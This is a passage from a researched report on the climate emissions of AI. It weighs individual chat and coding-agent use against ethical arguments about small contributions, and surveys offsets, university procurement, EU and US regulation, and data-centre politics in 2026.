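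AI can also help oil companies find methane leaks, and the IEA counts this among AI's climate benefits. But a company could truthfully report lower emissions per barrel while AI helped it sell more barrels. Stern and colleagues exclude AI's effects on emission-intensive activities, so their total includes savings from wind farms but not any increase from oil fields.

### General models in research

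Joshi's sources date from 2023 to 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since. Spencer and Singh wrote in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an April 2026 report for the IEA, that AI's rapidly improving capabilities make it more likely to reshape innovation.

General models already do some climate research, such as the geographical analysis that Hausfather gave to his coding agents. That is evidence that they contribute to research, but a faster analysis doesn't cut emissions until someone acts on it.

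The discoveries that Stern and colleagues cite came from specialised models. Google DeepMind's GNoME identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar panels. Someone still has to make such a material, show that it works and build a factory.

A fair way to credit a general model is to count the time it saves. Suppose a coding agent helps a team finish a contrail forecast six months early, and airlines using the forecast avoid a million tonnes of emissions a year. The agent can be credited with at most half a million tonnes, because the team would have finished six months later without it. On current evidence, general models probably speed up some useful climate research, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how many tonnes of emissions this avoids.

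### Can later savings justify emissions now?

By the IEA's figures, AI would need to deliver only a quarter of its potential emissions savings in 2035 to match the emissions of every data centre, before any rebound. But this doesn't make a strong case for building more data centres, because most of the savings come from applications that need little computing. Joshi reproduces forecasts from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. Society could use less generative AI and still keep most of the savings from traditional AI.

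The argument is stronger for general models if they speed up discoveries that smaller models can't make. Suppose training one emits 50,000 tonnes and creates a 1% chance that a technology saving 100 million tonnes a year arrives a year earlier. The expected saving is a million tonnes, 20 times the training emissions. But the 1% is invented, and someone could as easily assume a 1% chance that the model helps open a large oil field, which would increase emissions.

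The emissions also happen whether or not the savings do. A developer that cites future savings to justify its emissions could make its case more credible by setting a baseline in advance and reporting each year's measured savings against it. A model that eventually saves billions of tonnes could do the same work on cleaner electricity, so its expected savings are a poor reason to run it on coal or gas when a cleaner supply is available.

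## Decide as an individual user: does a very small contribution matter?

If savings elsewhere can't excuse AI's emissions, a user still has to ask whether their own share is large enough to matter. Ten chat answers a day cause about 0.3 kg of CO2e a year, at the 0.083 grams per median Gemini prompt calculated above. Hausfather's coding agents cause about 370 kg a year, over a thousand times as much.

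### The case for not worrying

In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley estimates that a prompt emits 0.28 grams in total, including emissions from training, hardware and idle chips. That is about 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions, or as much as driving a car four feet. He estimates that his vegan diet saves as much each year as giving up a million prompts, and that skipping a flight to Europe saves as much as giving up ten million. He concludes that people should use chatbots as much as they like and worry about something else.

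Hannah Ritchie, head of research at the data website Our World in Data, used to feel a little guilty about using ChatGPT. In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, she checked Masley's assumptions and came to agree with him. Willison quotes her advice that readers should stop worrying too. Ritchie also considered whether the energy estimates of the time were ten times too high. The lower figure is now the usual one, which strengthens her case.

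The conclusion also holds at much higher estimates. Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025) gives about five grams per query. At that rate, ten queries a day come to 18 kg a year, a thousandth of an average American's emissions.

One of Masley's supporting arguments is weaker. He says that an hour with a chatbot replaces an hour of something worse, such as driving. That may be true of someone who chats for fun, but a person who finishes work early with a chatbot's help might spend the free hour driving.

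### Do small things add up?

Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, describes both this camp and one that compares careful prompting to recycling or turning off the lights. Innes, a digital sustainability specialist at the British education nonprofit Jisc, accepts that one text query emits a fraction of a gram. But ChatGPT was already answering 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, that would be about 600 MWh a day. Innes writes that "negligible" describes one prompt, but not the effect of a couple of billion people each sending a hundred or so a day.

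Masley argues that a small share of one person's energy use is still a small share of the world's when everyone is counted. In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, he imagines someone who stops the microwave one second early and boasts about how much energy the world would save if everyone did the same. The savings would be large compared with one person's lifetime use, but tiny compared with the world's total use.

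Innes's own scenario supports Masley on this point. Two billion people sending a hundred prompts a day each would use 17.5 TWh a year at 0.24 Wh a prompt. On a grid that emits 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, that would cause about 6 million tonnes of emissions, or roughly one part in 9,000 of the world's total. A hundred prompts a day is about 35 times as many per person as ChatGPT's users were sending in 2025.

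The argument that a very small contribution doesn't matter fails when applied to one prompt at a time, because any activity looks negligible when cut into small enough pieces. Driving four feet produces negligible emissions, yet cars are a large source of emissions. It is fairer to count a person's use over a year, which still looks tiny for casual chat but not for heavy agent use.

### Heavy users

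Masley limits his case to chatbots. By his figures, his vegan diet saves as much as about a million prompts emit, while Hausfather's 370 kg equals about 1.3 million prompts. The two camps largely agree about energy use. Hausfather reports in The Climate Brink that Masley's June 2026 calculator estimates one large coding-agent session at about 459 Wh. He also reports that Ritchie's hypothetical heavy user needs 2.4 kWh a day, close to his own 3 kWh. Hausfather compares his yearly total to running an electric clothes dryer, or to about 8% of the emissions from a typical American petrol car.

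In *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, the software developer Hadley Wickham (2026) gives a higher estimate for himself of about 780 kg of emissions a year from his coding agents, compared with 25,400 kg from the 45 flights he took in twelve months.

Wickham's estimate of 780 kg is probably too high. He worked out the energy used per dollar for an open model, Kimi K3, and applied it to all his spending, which assumes that more expensive models use proportionally more energy. He also seems to count idle capacity twice, which raises the energy per token by about a third. He used about 6 billion tokens in six months, and at Hausfather's average energy per token, his yearly emissions would be closer to 210 kg. Either figure is small compared with the emissions from his flights.

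### Does comparison excuse everything?

Critics of these comparisons object that something worse always exists. Joshi made this complaint in September 2026 about an article by Al Gore. He conceded that methane from landfill sites does more harm than data centres, but argued that many useful climate measures would also save less than dealing with landfill. If that were a reason to ignore data centres, people could dismiss all of those measures too.

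Joshi was writing about an industry, and he is right about that, because governments can deal with landfill and data centres at the same time. A person's attention is more limited, so someone who wants to cut a tonne of emissions does better to start with flights, heating or diet. Masley's rule is to compare personal AI use with one's whole footprint rather than with very efficient things such as Google searches. This partly answers the objection, because it doesn't depend on finding something worse.

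The effort a saving takes matters as well as its size. Cancelling an automatic AI summary that nobody reads takes a few seconds and loses nothing, so it is still reasonable to do even though it saves little. The Conversation's *Your AI habit is wasting precious resources* (2026) compares everyday AI use to sending a large truck across the street with one envelope. The comparison is fair as a criticism of using needlessly powerful tools, but it exaggerates the scale of the emissions. A heavy diesel truck emits about 20 grams of CO2 in 20 metres, as much as 250 median chat answers.

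In *Is it really necessary to generate another image?* (Pare, 2026), Kaveh Madani, who led a United Nations investigation of AI's footprint, discusses what users can do. The question in the title is more important to ask about video than about images. At the 67 Wh estimated above, one clip causes about 23 grams of emissions, as much as nine chat answers a day for a month.

### One Sunday drive

Philosophers had this argument about cars long before chatbots. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to take a fuel-hungry car out on a Sunday just for fun. His argument runs roughly as follows:

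1. The drive is wrong on climate grounds only if some defensible moral principle condemns it.
2. A principle against causing harm doesn't, because climate change will happen whether or not he drives, and his drive alone couldn't bring it about. Someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already going to flood doesn't cause the flood.
3. Other principles, such as those about what would happen if everyone did the same, either permit the drive or forbid too many innocent things.
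4. So nobody has shown that the drive is wrong. Governments have a duty to act, and individuals should press them to do it.

The second step is the weakest, because an act can make a harm slightly worse or slightly more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. The conclusion is also awkward for anyone who judges acts by their results, because people who all follow this reasoning could together produce a disaster, as Voiron and Puumala (2025) point out in *Climate, Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*.

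### Kagan's thresholds and Nefsky's reply

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) answers by calculating the expected effect of a single purchase. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a new order. Each buyer therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken.

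The same reasoning applies to AI. If a provider adds a rack of servers for every 50 million extra answers a day, one more daily answer has a 1 in 50 million chance of making the provider add one. The expected increase is therefore one 50-millionth of a rack, which is one daily answer's share of the equipment.

Kagan also considers cases with no obvious threshold, such as one in which a thousand people each add an imperceptible amount to someone's pain. He argues that at least one of the additions must make a difference, because otherwise all of them together couldn't.

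Julia Nefsky denies this in a reply, also from 2011. The victim may be unable to tell any setting from the next and still be in agony at the last one, just as grains of sand can add up to a heap without any single grain making the difference. She also argues that even where thresholds exist, each person's chance of crossing one may be too small for Kagan's calculations to work.

Budolfson makes a related point about meat. Shops and suppliers carry slack, so one purchase may be much less likely to affect production than the simple sum implies. AI companies have slack too, since they build for forecasts and investors as well as for current use. If they add capacity for only half of new demand over the years, the expected effect is half as large, but it isn't zero.

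Nefsky's objection is weaker once the electricity has been used. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total CO2 people have emitted, and a death, unlike a pain, is close to all-or-nothing. Broome argued in 2019 that the weather is so sensitive that even one drive will eventually change who suffers from storms. The drive may save some people and kill others, but the extra CO2 makes harm more likely on balance. In 2018, Ewan Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong denied that the harm of climate change can be divided among single drives in this way.

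### One death per 4,434 tonnes

In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), R. Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes of CO2 emitted in 2020 would cause one expected death by 2100. He added a relationship between temperature and death rates to a standard model of the climate and economy, then compared the deaths with and without extra emissions.

| Source of emissions | CO2e | Expected deaths |
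|---|---|---|
| One median chat answer | 0.083 g | About 2 in 100 billion |
| Ten answers a day for a year | 0.3 kg | 1 in 15 million |
| Hausfather's agents for a year | 370 kg | 1 in 12,000 (0.00008) |
| Wickham's flights in twelve months | 25,400 kg | 1 in 175 |
| An average American's year | 18 tonnes | 1 in 250 |

Bressler's main result assumes the world warms by about 4.1°C by 2100. With strong emission cuts, deaths per tonne fall by about half. He counts only deaths from heat, minus the deaths from cold that warming prevents. He leaves out deaths from floods, hunger, disease and war, and all deaths after 2100. His high estimate is three times the central one. His low estimate is below zero, which would mean that warming prevents more deaths from cold than it causes from heat.

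John Nolt's *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011) uses a cruder method. Nolt calculates that an average American's lifetime emissions are about one two-billionth of the relevant world total. If climate change kills or seriously harms four billion people over the next thousand years, the American's share is two people. Nolt puts the figure at one or two.

Bressler's figure implies about 0.3 deaths for the same lifetime of emissions. The estimates are closer than they look, because Nolt counts serious suffering as well as death and covers a much longer period. But Nolt assumes his figure of four billion, and his method, like that of Archer and colleagues, gives the average harm per tonne, not the harm from one additional tonne.

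### Is such a small risk a reason?

Some people treat risks below a certain size as zero, but if every user does this, they ignore harm that adds up across all of them. One ChatGPT prompt has a two in 100 billion chance of causing a death. At 0.083 grams each, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts would cause about 76,000 tonnes of emissions a year, or 17 expected deaths. The result also depends on whether a person applies the cutoff to one answer or a year of them.

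It is more sensible to weigh the risk according to its size, which is small. If each death shortens a life by ten years, a year of Hausfather's agent use takes an expected seven hours or so from other people's lives, and one chat answer takes about six thousandths of a second. Even that tiny loss is a reason not to request an answer that nobody will read, but almost any real use outweighs it. Seven hours is still a modest loss for a year of useful research, but it is too much for work with no value.

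Weighing hours this way treats the user and the victims as one person, even though the user gains the time and someone else loses it.

### Broome's injustice and the offsets that may not work

Broome makes that objection central in *Climate Matters* (2012). He separates the duty to do good from the duty of justice, which forbids harming others for one's own benefit without compensating them. Emissions do harm, the emitter usually benefits, and no one compensates the victims. He concludes that emitting is unjust even when its benefits exceed its harms.

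Broome's remedy is to offset emissions by paying for a project that prevents or removes as much greenhouse gas as one emits. If the project works, the emitter adds nothing to the atmosphere and so, on Broome's view, does no wrong. He doesn't think offsetting is the best use of money, since a gift to a good health charity might save more lives, but he thinks justice requires it anyway.

Critics can deny that emitting a fraction of a gram wrongs anyone. They can also say that an offset in another country changes who suffers rather than preventing harm, especially if weather is as sensitive to small changes as Broome says. The more serious, practical objection is that most offsets seem not to work.

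McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* reproduces evidence on carbon offsets collected by the campaign group Reclaim Finance. A peer-reviewed study found that fewer than 16% of the offsets issued up to 2024 were likely to represent real emissions reductions. A European Commission study of the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, the largest offset scheme, judged that only 2% of the scheme's projects were highly likely to have needed the offset money to go ahead.

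At an assumed $10 a tonne for credits, offsetting Hausfather's agents would cost $3.70 a year if every credit worked. If 16% work, he would need 2.3 tonnes of credits, for $23. He would also have to spread the purchase across projects or check them himself, because extra credits from one bad project would still remove nothing. Permanently removing carbon dioxide from the air is easier to verify but far more expensive. At an illustrative $600 a tonne, it would cost him about $220, while the casual user would pay 18 cents.

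A user can offset AI emissions without buying carbon credits by cutting their own emissions elsewhere. Wickham's flights average about 560 kg each, so giving up one or two a year would more than offset his coding agents' emissions. But the threshold problem applies here too, because the plane usually flies with or without him.

### Duties that don't depend on making a difference

On a fairness view, a person shouldn't emit more than their share of what the atmosphere can absorb, regardless of how much effect their excess has. This changes Masley's comparison, because the average American's 18 tonnes a year is far above any equal share that would stop warming. If the share were two tonnes a year, the emissions from Hausfather's agents would be nearly a fifth of it, compared with 2% of the American average. Ten chat answers a day would still use less than a five-thousandth of the share. The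 view is harder to apply while no agreement assigns shares. Baylor Johnson argued in 2003 that without such an agreement, a person's duty is to work for one, and that cutting back alone achieves little.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are responsible for a joint wrong they knowingly join, even if it would have happened without them. This idea of complicity applies poorly to emissions in general, because chatbot users share no plan to warm the planet. It applies better when a subscriber pays a particular company that runs turbines without permits near people's homes. Changing provider is then a reasonable response, however small the emissions at stake.

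Elizabeth Cripps, in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), argues that duties to promote collective action come before duties to live as if a fair scheme already existed or to help victims directly. Innes (2025), in *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use's environmental impact*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. He calls moving responsibility from companies to their customers "green shifting", and he wants users to demand energy data and cleaner power instead of blaming themselves.

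Political action faces a similar problem, since one letter rarely changes anything, but its possible effect is much larger. A 1 in 10 million chance of influencing a decision that saves 10 million tonnes has an expected saving of one tonne, nearly three times Hausfather's yearly emissions. Anyone who supports campaigning for this reason can't easily dismiss small expected harms. This is a problem for Sinnott-Armstrong unless he bases the political duty on something other than results.

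People don't have to choose between individual and collective action. Popula's *Pascal's Climate* (2019) describes a "cottage industry" of telling people that individual action is meaningless. In *Gernot Wagner on how individual actions can combat climate change*, the economist argues that personal efforts matter when they gather momentum across society. That is plausible for solar panels, which neighbours can see and copy. Nobody sees a prompt that someone decided not to send, so it influences others only if the person talks about it, and listeners may then conclude that chatbots matter more than flights.

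### What each view advises

| View | Casual chat user | Heavy agent user |
|---|---|---|
| Sinnott-Armstrong | No proven duty to cut back; press governments to act | The same |
| Expected harm (Kagan) | Skip only answers of no use | Drop low-value sessions and use smaller models |
| Nefsky's objection | Expected harm may give no reason to cut back | The same, though other moral reasons may apply |
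| Justice (Broome) | Offset, for less than 20 cents a year | Offset with reliable projects, or cut emissions |
| Fair share | Nothing worth changing | Cut AI use or something else |
| Complicity (Kutz) | Avoid a provider that does particular wrong | The same, with more money at stake |
| Collective change (Cripps) | Press for disclosure and clean power | The same, and use one's influence as a large customer |

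None of these views gives a casual user much reason to cut back on text chat. Jisc advises having a clear reason for using AI and writing prompts that limit unnecessary output. Such advice does no harm, but halving the emissions of a median chat answer saves only about 0.04 grams. People who make videos every day can reduce their emissions more by making fewer.

Hausfather tries not to use several agents for trivial jobs and sends simple tasks to smaller models, which he estimates use a fifth to a seventh as much energy per token. Starting a new session for each unrelated job should also help, because agents repeatedly reload old text. If he moved half of his current agent work, measured by electricity, to models that use a sixth as much, he would cut his emissions by about 150 kg a year, as much as half a million of Masley's prompts emit. He recommends neither guilt nor abstinence for heavy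 users, and he expects cleaner electricity to do far more than restraint, since it could cut his AI emissions by about 90%.

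## Decide as an organisation or a government

A university that buys a chatbot for every student, or a state that approves a data centre, makes one choice for thousands or millions of people. At that scale it is harder to claim that the emissions are too small to matter, but people still disagree about whether they should affect such decisions at all.

### Whether emissions belong in the decision

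The most demanding view is that the emissions from every AI deployment should have to be justified. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe argued in *Sustainable AI* (2021) that developers should ask whether training or adjusting a model for a task is proportionate to the environmental harm. Schön and colleagues propose compulsory assessments for developers that would include such a test. BSR, a business network that advises companies on sustainability, recommends a milder, voluntary version in which a company asks whether AI is the right tool and whether the expected benefit outweighs the footprint.

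Assessments cost money too. If an assessment takes 50 hours of staff time at $30 an hour and leads on average to a 20% cut in emissions, it is worth doing only when the AI use causes more than $7,500 of climate damage. At $190 of damage per tonne of CO2, that threshold is about 39 tonnes, the emissions from roughly 100 MWh of average American electricity. At $1,000 a tonne, it falls to about 20 MWh. Compulsory assessment therefore makes sense for a new data centre or a national contract, but not for a department's ten subscriptions. Somebody also has to judge the social benefit. A regulator that could block a model for being frivolous would have a lot of power over what people read and write, and carbon is a weak reason to give anyone that power.

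Many economists would rather charge for each tonne of carbon according to the damage it does, and let people decide which uses are worth the price. Garland and Heneghan put average American electricity at 384 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, so a charge of $190 a tonne would add 7.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. That adds about two thousandths of a cent to a 0.3 Wh answer, too little to change how many questions people ask. But a data centre that draws 100 MW all year would pay $64 million at that average, compared with less than $10 million on a grid that emits 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. The charge would mainly change where companies build data centres and what power they buy.

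This argument works only if the charge exists. The United States has no national carbon price, and the White House has told agencies to stop putting a value on emissions in nearly all cases. In most American states, a decision left to the market is made without a price on emissions.

Others would give emissions little weight because AI's benefits are so much larger, and for ordinary chat the arithmetic supports them. President Trump has made a similar case for data centres, saying that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one for the jobs and taxes (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). But large benefits, including AI's promised climate savings, are a poor reason to use dirty electricity when a cleaner supply is available.

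Henry Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) criticises plain cost comparisons for treating methane from a poor farmer's rice field like exhaust from a rich person's sports car, although the farmer needs the rice to live. If the world can emit only a limited amount, Shue thinks essential uses should come first and the rich should give up luxuries before anyone asks the poor to give up necessities.

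AI is hard to rank in this way because a clinic's translation tool and a novelty video generator may run in the same building. New York tried a rough version in July 2026, when it paused state permits for large data centres but exempted those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. Because the exemption applies to whole buildings rather than individual uses, a commercial data centre that processes doctors' questions among millions of others probably wouldn't qualify, while a university's own centre could.

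Ranking makes more sense when a resource is already scarce. Requests to connect data centres to New York's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). If the grid can't serve everyone, connecting a data centre first may delay a factory or a housing estate, so somebody has to choose which to connect first. Ranking individual chat questions would achieve almost nothing, because each answer uses so little of any carbon budget.

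If the carbon price is close to the damage that emissions cause, there is little need to assess emissions case by case. Without such a price, it makes sense to count emissions only in large decisions.

### What extra demand does under a cap

The European Union caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit, and the EU issues fewer allowances each year.

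Suppose the cap allows 1,000 tonnes, and a new data centre makes power stations burn enough extra gas to emit another 10 tonnes. The power companies have to buy 10 allowances from someone else. The price rises until a steelworks or another power station finds it cheaper to cut 10 tonnes than to keep its allowances. Total emissions stay at 1,000 tonnes, but the data centre raises the carbon price for everyone under the cap.

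Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another. It also applies to cutting AI use. If a university in Milan halves its use, it frees allowances that another organisation can use.

Real caps leak in several ways:

- They cover only some emissions. The EU's cap does not cover a chip factory in Taiwan or a prompt that a French student sends to a data centre in Virginia.
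- The number of allowances can change. The EU moves allowances into a reserve when companies hold a large surplus, and under rules that took effect in 2023 it has cancelled some of them. Lower demand in a year of surplus can therefore reduce the eventual total.
- Politicians set the cap. If data centres push the price high enough, voters may demand a looser one.

A group of north-eastern American states, including New York, also caps power-station emissions. It releases extra allowances when the price passes a set level, so large new demand can raise emissions there despite the cap. Emissions from power imported from states outside the group can also fall outside the cap.

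A European buyer can therefore expect a binding cap to offset much of the extra emissions from electricity, but not those from hardware or from computing abroad. An average carbon intensity is the right figure for the buyer's carbon accounts, but it overstates how much the decision changes emissions.

### Does AI deserve different treatment?

A tonne of CO2 does the same harm whether it comes from a chatbot or an aluminium smelter, which is a good reason to tax both at the same rate. A special charge on AI could raise emissions if it led a company to drop software that saves heating fuel.

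People who want special rules for AI point out that its electricity demand is growing unusually fast, that a handful of companies control most of it, and that those companies publish little. Many of those companies also plan to burn gas on site. These are good reasons for regulation, but most apply equally to a cryptocurrency mine of the same size. A rule for every large new electricity user would deal with the problem without making officials decide which computing counts as AI.

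Data centres may also be more flexible than other large users. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, describe a trial in which software cut an Oracle data centre's power use by 25% for three hours by slowing or postponing less urgent work. They also cite a Duke University study which found that the American grid could take roughly 100 gigawatts of extra data centres without new power stations if those data centres used less power in the few hours of highest demand. A regulator could reasonably expect more flexibility from a data centre that can postpone work than from a hospital. Reducing use at peak times would save money on new power stations, but it wouldn't necessarily cut emissions, since existing gas and coal plants might run for more hours.

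### A university of 20,000 students

The table applies the American average of 384 grams per kilowatt-hour to the three scenarios that Garland and Heneghan modelled for a university of this size. The figures leave out training and hardware.

| Scenario | Electricity a year | Emissions | Damage at $190 a tonne | Damage at $1,000 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, people mostly use AI on their own initiative | 17.3 MWh | 6.6 tonnes | $1,300 | $6,600 |
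| 2026, the university provides licences and training | 53.9 MWh | 20.7 tonnes | $3,900 | $20,700 |
| 2030, heavy use of agents at today's efficiency | 287.4 MWh | 110 tonnes | $21,000 | $110,000 |

Students and staff already use chatbots, so there would be some emissions even if the university didn't buy licences. Buying them adds the difference between the first two rows, about 14 tonnes a year, or $2,700 of damage at $190 a tonne. If licences cost an illustrative $30 per student, the university would pay $600,000, and the climate damage would be less than half a percent of that.

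At $30 an hour, the licences would have to save 90 hours a year across the whole university to make up for the damage from their emissions. Ten people discussing the emissions for nine hours each would cost as much as that damage. Even at $1,000 a tonne, saving two minutes per student per year would more than make up for it. The university should base its decision on whether students learn more or less with the licences.

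The university's other emissions support the same conclusion. Garland and Heneghan found that AI use now typically adds around 0.1% to the supply-chain emissions that 21 Australian universities report. Wickham's flights averaged 560 kg each, so cancelling 25 similar staff flights would offset the extra 14 tonnes.

The answer could change by 2030. In the heavy-use scenario, AI exceeded 1% of supply-chain emissions at 8 of the 21 universities. Efficiency would have to improve 5.3-fold to keep electricity use at the level in the second row. A university signing a long contract should ask for usage data now, while the amounts are small, so it can see whether agents are pushing them up.

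### Defaults, smaller models and cleaner regions

Once a university has decided to buy, it can still reduce the emissions. The table compares three ways to do this, and the usage figures in the first row are invented.

| Choice | Assumption | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| Make automatic email summaries optional | 22,000 people get 20 a day for 230 days and read a tenth of them | 24 MWh, 9 tonnes |
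| Send simpler work to smaller models | Half the work in the second scenario moves to models that use a fifth as much | 22 MWh, 8 tonnes |
| Use data centres in France instead of the US | The grid emits 41 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 384 | No electricity, 18 tonnes |

The summaries would use about 26 MWh, 1.5 times as much as all the queries people now make deliberately. This assumes 0.26 Wh per summary, the modelled average for general chat, though a small model could need much less. Turning the summaries off by default is still the best place to start, because it needs no data from the provider and anyone who wants them can switch them back on.

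Smaller models save electricity only if people don't have to keep retrying or go back to the large one. Garland and Heneghan regard choosing lighter models for simple tasks as a direct way to manage emissions. A university can do this by making the lighter model the default and letting people switch easily to the larger one.

Moving AI work from the United States to France gives the largest calculated cut in emissions. Whether emissions actually fall depends on what happens to the American machines. If they stand idle, US power plants burn less gas, and the EU's emissions cap limits the increase in Europe. If the provider sells the freed capacity to another customer, which is likely while chips are scarce, American emissions hardly change. Most buyers of chat subscriptions can't choose a region, but customers who run models through a cloud service often can.

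### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document the known or estimated energy consumption of each model. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. The wording doesn't specify whether this covers training, inference or both.

A voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, is more specific. According to Tanner and colleagues, it asks for the energy used in training, but for inference it asks only for a benchmarked amount of computation. This is a poor substitute for a measure of electricity use. Estimates of how close chips come to full speed during inference differ widely, so the same amount of computation could use several times more electricity on one service than on another.

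The electricity used to answer a query therefore remains largely outside the rules. The documentation goes to regulators, so a university choosing between two chatbots can't use it. When Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, it objected to legal uncertainty in general, not to the energy questions.

A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and share of renewable energy each year. The European Commission designed these reports as the first step towards a common rating scheme, which would let customers compare buildings. A good rating would show that a building wastes little power on cooling, but it wouldn't show whether the AI models running there are efficient or whether anyone wants their output. The reports don't separate AI from other computing, and they don't cover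 data centres outside the EU that serve European users.

### What American law requires

Federal law requires much less. Tanner and colleagues wrote in a briefing for a November 2025 meeting that technology companies faced few, if any, requirements to disclose the energy used in training or the carbon footprint of their AI operations in a consistent, verifiable way. The Department of Energy was instead planning to support data centres on federal land.

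States have moved in the other direction. Bernard, who tracks data-centre bills for an environmental justice group, found that 32% of the bills in his 2025 review offered new or larger incentives, compared with 11% of the 473 bills he counted in the 2026 sessions (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*). Older incentives can be large, and Tanner and colleagues report that Texas was set to give data centres more than $1 billion in subsidies in 2025. A state that wants to restrain the growth of data centres could start by ending such subsidies.

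New York has gone furthest in restricting data centres. Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits to data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It doesn't affect local permits or projects whose state applications were already complete.

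State legislators want stricter rules. Their Responsible Data Center Development Act would generally apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). The bill was on its way to the governor in early December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

A pause gives a state time to write rules, but it can also send projects elsewhere. If a developer builds in Ohio instead of New York, the grid there has no carbon cap, and global emissions could rise. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) found supporters of AI worried that New York's example would encourage Democrats in other states to add restrictions. Some critics outside the industry also have doubts about pauses. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Turner Lee and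 West, 2026) argues that governments need to hold companies accountable, which a pause alone doesn't do.

Other states have been reluctant to copy New York. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict new data centres, and Maine's legislature approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it (Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Cities and counties have imposed most of the restrictions so far. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*).

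New Jersey addressed electricity bills directly. One of three laws it passed in July creates a separate process for setting data centres' electricity rates, and another requires utilities to get state approval before building some kinds of power line at customers' expense. Environmental campaigners praised the laws in readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026). Such laws can protect households but don't limit carbon. If they make grid power more expensive for a data centre, they could encourage its owner to burn gas on site.

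### Data centres in the November 2026 elections

Electricity bills turned data centres into an election issue. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to the Altoona Mirror's *AI data centers took beating in midterm elections* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Several of these states have many data centres.

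Local votes dealt with data centres more directly, through 41 ballot measures. The day after the election, only one, in North Dakota, looked set to fail, according to a Ballotpedia count reported by Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that dozens of the successful measures opposed data centres.

These results don't show that data centres decided the election. They weren't among most voters' top issues, and Democrats often mentioned them as part of a broader campaign about the cost of living. Clayton Tucker, who was elected Texas agriculture commissioner, said his promise to fight data centres was critical to his victory, but winning candidates are poor judges of why they won. The ballot measures are better evidence, at least about the places that held them.

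Carbon played a small part in the opposition to data centres. Levy describes an alliance of conservative farmers and left-leaning environmental groups who share worries about water, pollution and farmland. Barrett (2026), in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, emphasises power bills. So new state rules will probably focus on who pays for the grid and where developers may build. Trump can veto federal restrictions, so the states are likely to act first.

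### Standards for measuring AI's footprint

Rules about emissions need an agreed way to measure them. The international standards in the ISO/IEC 30134 series define measures such as power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water use for data centres. An inspector can use these to compare two data centres, but they don't distinguish AI from other computing. A working group at the engineering association IEEE is developing a standard, P7100, that would cover training and inference separately from general computing. The Green Software Foundation's specification for AI already gives a score per unit of use. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is still revising its rules on purchased electricity.

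BSR finds that no approach has yet become a widely adopted standard. The G7 group of rich democracies asks AI companies about environmental risks in a common, voluntary questionnaire, and 18 of the first 20 responses mentioned energy or the environment, according to Tanner and colleagues. But without a standard, the companies could choose their own measures, so readers can't use the answers to rank them.

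### Which tool solves which problem

| Tool | Problem it solves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Customers and regulators can't compare services | Nobody has to emit less |
| Carbon price or cap | Emitters don't pay for climate damage | Smog, water use and unfair electricity bills |
| Procurement | Providers have little reason to answer one user's questions | Everyone else's use |
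| Siting and electricity-rate rules | Neighbours and other customers bear the costs | Projects may move to dirtier grids |

A carbon price or an emissions cap is the best tool for limiting the climate damage, because it covers AI along with every other use of electricity and doesn't require anyone to judge individual prompts. It is also the tool the United States is least likely to adopt soon. Until it does, a state could require large new electricity users to provide new clean power. That would be cruder, since it wouldn't charge for emissions from existing data centres, but it would address the growth in demand.

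Disclosure should come early because it is cheap and makes the other tools work better. Google has shown that a provider can measure its own service's energy use. Garland and Heneghan want providers to report the mean energy for each kind of task, the number of model calls behind a request, and what the figures include. If companies object that these details would help competitors, a regulator could publish the energy per task and keep the model's design and total use confidential.

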